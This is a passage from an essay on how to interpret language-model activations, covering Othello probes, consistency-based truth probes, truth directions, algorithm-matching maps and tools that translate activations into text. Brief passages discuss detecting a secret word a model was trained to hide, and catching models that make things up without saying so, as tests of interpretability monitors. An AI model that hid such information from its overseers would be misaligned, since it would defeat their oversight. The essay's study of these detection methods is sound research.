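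| Black, white, empty | Linear probe | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear probe | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear probe | 99.6% |

The labels matter so much because the players alternate. A disc is black if it is "mine" and the move number is odd, or "yours" and the move number is even. A weighted sum of those facts can't express this condition, so a linear probe does badly at detecting "black" even when the activations contain everything needed to work it out. We could equally define "mine" in terms of "black" and the move number, just as we can define green in terms of grue. The legal moves depend on whose discs are whose, and the rules are otherwise the same for both colors, although black and white are the obvious categories for anyone looking at the board.

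Interventions hardly distinguish the black-and-white code from the "mine" and "yours" code. Without intervention, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the legal moves on the board with one disc flipped. Changing the activations with the nonlinear black-and-white probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding a "mine" or "yours" vector reduced it to 0.10. The network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, provide better evidence for "mine" and "yours", because some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

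Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". The failure of the first linear probes depended on the researchers' labels as well as the network, but it was easy to mistake for a fact about the network alone. Nanda and colleagues also doubt that there is always one right set of labels. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that the neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, or that it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

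The labels used to train probes can't account for all of the structure that probes find. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar board features. But even a correct reading of the board may not explain every move. Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues' network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

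### Consistency does not identify knowledge

Anyone can work out an Othello position from the moves, so the labels are easy to get. It is much harder to label what a language model believes, because it may believe something false or know something that we don't. Collin Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a method without labels, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It then looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities. If *p*₊ is the output for "Yes" and *p*₋ the output for "No", the method tries to minimize

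(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can pass this test perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output "yes" for every question with an even number of letters and "no" for the rest. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so *p*₊ = 1, *p*₋ = 0, and both terms are zero. They also proved that, in a corrected version of the test, reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions leaves its score unchanged. In effect, this applies the negating interpretation function to some questions and not to others.

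These proofs show only that such probes exist, but experiments have shown that training sometimes finds them. Farquhar and colleagues gave a model called Chinchilla a set of film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The unsupervised probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many had learned to detect the added word. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes appeared to predict her opinion rather than the review's real sentiment, though they may only have been detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the proposed answer.

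Adding more consistency requirements may not fix the method, because Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what many other people believe, and those beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own. Karl's bubble raised a similar problem, since coherence did not rule out enough interpretations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore combine coherence with three other criteria: accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Accuracy works much as charity did for Davidson, since it favors interpretations on which the model is mostly right.

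### How stable is a truth direction?

With labeled statements, researchers can look for a "truth direction", a line through the space of activations along which true and false statements separate. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. We should expect this failure if the probes had learned a rival to truth. Call a statement true* if it is affirmative and true, or negated and false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could have learned either truth or truth*, because the two agree on all of those statements. The earlier researchers found that they could represent truth for both kinds of statement by using two directions.

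Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and later layers for reasoning tasks. They also found that instructing the model to judge whether statements are correct changed the directions and how well the probes worked on new material. In the small models studied in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a single direction captured less of what a full linear probe could find when there were more facts the model couldn't produce.

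*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests stability by changing which statements are labelled true while keeping the layer fixed. It then compares the statements the model is judged to believe before and after the change. These judgements tend to be more stable for familiar material.

None of this proves that models lack beliefs, since a model could store the same belief in different ways in different layers. But a probe that works on one kind of statement is a partial interpretation function, and we need new evidence before extending it to other kinds.

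### Matching any network to any algorithm

Some researchers try to match a whole algorithm to a network, instead of reading one label at a time. Suppose the network is given two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, we run it on two inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold the answer for the first pair from one run to the other, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

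These activations may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first redescribe them with an invertible function called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any alignment map at all, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
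- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Some networks may not meet the second and third conditions, but Sutter and colleagues think real language models come close. Their experiments went further than the theorem, because they also matched algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a complex enough map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to language models with random weights, presumably because the map itself had learned to do part of the task.

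The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that generalization to new cases should be crucial to such analyses. They suggest allowing only linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps followed the model's progress at the name task more closely, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that this favors linear maps.

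Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out any computation, if the definition is loose enough. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because we can use the map to control it. But implementation in this sense may not explain much. When we say that a child solves the task with faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect her to succeed with arrows too. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this of a network.

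They also point out that the most accurate match isn't always the best one. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same. We can say that it represents sameness and makes a mistake about this pair, or that it represents a slightly different relation and is always right. This is like the choice between addition and quaddition. If we always chose the more accurate match, a network could never misrepresent anything.

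Allowing only linear maps does not solve the whole problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an English language model that makes verbs agree with plural subjects. If we add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but affects nothing else, a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined feature from a sentence about a woman to one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

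They found features of this kind in real models. In one experiment, a linear map seemed to locate the "carry the one" step in a model that adds two-digit numbers. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map had used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions, but not proof, because it might have compensated in some other way. Geiger and colleagues' account of representation helps explain the problem with such features. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses *that information*. Here, one direction carries the information, another has the effect, and only the researcher's map connects them.

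### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, which brings them closer to the thought log that Chalmers proposed. One such tool, the activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of a language model that answers questions about activations inserted into its prompt. Developers train it on questions with known answers, such as the content of a hidden instruction or which words came next. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests these models on different tasks, including identifying a secret word that a model was trained to hide, which is a good test because the experimenters know the word.

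Other results are harder to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles give made-up or vague answers, and that "text inversion" can distort evaluations. An oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer by reading it, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show what the model did with the text. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can miss particular concepts that are present in the activations.

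In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method in which one model turns an activation into a short English text and a second turns the text back into an activation. The method doesn't rely on questions with known answers. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the pair gets a high score if the reconstructed activation is close to the original, and the texts become more informative as the scores improve.

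But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose the first model wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the second had learned the same swap. The reconstruction would be just as good, for the same reason that a permuted reference scheme preserves truth conditions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two features of the training that make such a swap unlikely. Both models start as copies of a model that already uses English, and both first train on explanations written by another language model. So the support for the commonsense function comes mostly from this training in English, and the reconstruction score adds little.

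*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the texts also contain false claims about the input, and that further training doesn't make these less frequent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that as training continues, the texts become more useful for predicting what the model will do but include more unsupported details. An interpretation can therefore improve by one standard while getting worse by another. The same paper limits the growth of unsupported details by training on the whole range of activations that fit a text, instead of a single reconstruction.

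A more direct check is to use the texts to investigate a model whose behavior the experimenters already understand. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test whether the texts reveal that a hint misled a model, or that the model made something up without saying so. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but long training made some worse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that successful prediction can't show whether a text describes what an activation pattern does or something that merely goes along with it, and that the second kind of description may fail when the data change.

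### Which standards depend on us

Nobody's preferences affect whether adding a vector changes a network's next move, so intervention is an independent test of a reading. Failing it counts heavily against the reading, but too many readings pass, including the one on which gender controls the verb.

Simplicity is less arbitrary to judge for a network than it was when we compared reference schemes by naturalness, where the ranking depended on which properties we took as basic. A network's layers work largely by computing weighted sums, and later layers can easily use whatever a weighted sum expresses. So "mine" is simpler than "black" for the Othello network, even if people find "black" more natural. But linear readings aren't always correct. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in clearly nonlinear ways. We also have to decide how much accuracy to give up when a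 simple reading is slightly less accurate than a complicated one.

We choose which new cases to test a map on, and our choice reflects what we want to know about the system. Once we have chosen the cases, though, whether the map predicts them correctly doesn't depend on us. The map that matched random networks to an algorithm failed on new names, and it would have failed no matter who ran the test. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

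Some rival readings survive all three tests. Suppose we swap the row and column of every Othello square, so that C4 becomes D3 and E3 becomes C5. The starting position stays the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game. If we read every token and probe result this way, our interpretation is just as simple, our interventions succeed just as often, and we predict new moves just as well. For a network trained on randomly generated games, only the programmers' use of the labels makes "C4" stand for C4. Li and colleagues also trained a network on records of championship games. There, "C4" refers to the square where somebody put a disc, because somebody wrote the move down that way. The commonsense function would rely on the same kind of history.
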